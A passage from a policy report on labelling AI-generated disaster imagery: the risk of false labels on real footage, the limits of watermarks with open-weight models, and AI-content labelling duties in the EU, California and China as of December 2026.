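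A more serious objection is that platforms might label real footage as AI-generated. Viewers already doubted a genuine video from the US Air Force's Hurricane Hunters during Melissa, according to The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*. Half of the people in the focus groups of Höltervennhoff and colleagues worried more about unlabelled fakes than about false labels. A few reasoned that other pictures of the same event would show that a real photograph was genuine, but the first picture from a village cut off by a landslide has no others to support it. Detectors raise too many false alarms, so platforms can keep such mistakes rare by labelling only what a mark or the uploader identifies as AI-generated. They can also decide appeals within hours during a disaster. It also helps that the EU guidelines don't require a mark on a photograph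 that someone has only brightened or cropped with AI, or on text that AI has only translated, such as a trapped resident's plea for help.

The hardest problem is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, so no company can refuse a user's prompts. Users can also remove the code that adds a watermark. One such model, Stable Diffusion, has made scenes very like the Shizuoka fakes of 2022. But most people use whatever is easiest, and several of the best-known recent fakes came from Google or OpenAI tools that mark their output. Marks can therefore expose many careless fakes, but not those made by people determined to avoid marking.

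### What the law requires

As of December 2026, companies have labelling or disclosure duties in the EU, California and China.

| Place | Generators | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Must add a machine-readable mark | Encouraged to preserve marks; the largest must reduce serious risks, and labels are one option |
| California | Must embed data that people can verify | Duties enacted, due to start in 2027 |
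| China | Must add visible labels and hidden metadata | Must check for AI content and label it |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires AI generators to mark their output. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that generators already on the market had until December 2 to start. The marks must be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply.

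People who use AI professionally must also put a visible label on deepfakes, and the generator's hidden mark doesn't count as one. The European Commission defines deepfakes broadly enough to include a realistic depiction of a flood in a town that could plausibly exist, whether or not the maker meant to deceive anyone. Its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* exempts people acting privately, including those who post deepfakes on social media, but someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. A page that makes its money from deepfakes of storms would therefore need to label them, but a private person who posted one as a prank would not.

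The duty also falls on whoever uses the AI system. Someone who only copies a labelled clip to another platform, as happened with the San Francisco video, hasn't used an AI system, so they probably have no duty to keep the label. The guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent labels among the steps that very large platforms can take against serious risks, and it covers fakes made with any tool.

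California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026. It requires AI-generated images and audio to carry embedded data that people can verify and track (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The act originally applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. The state removed that threshold on September 30, effective immediately (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*). A 2025 amendment added duties for large platforms, sites that host generators, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. As passed, the amendment set January 1, 2027 as the start date for platforms, so their duties don't apply yet.

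China's rules, in force since September 2025, require the most of platforms. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden AI metadata, label the files that contain it, and mark other content as suspected AI when they detect signs of it. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels.

None of these labelling laws seems to have a special rule for emergencies. The closest is a provision in the Digital Services Act that lets the European Commission order very large platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or health. The Act's preamble gives earthquakes and hurricanes as examples of such crises. The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power in a flood or wildfire, and the procedure, which starts with a recommendation from a board of national regulators, would probably be too slow for the first day of one. The Act also provides for voluntary crisis protocols, under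 which platforms could display official information prominently.
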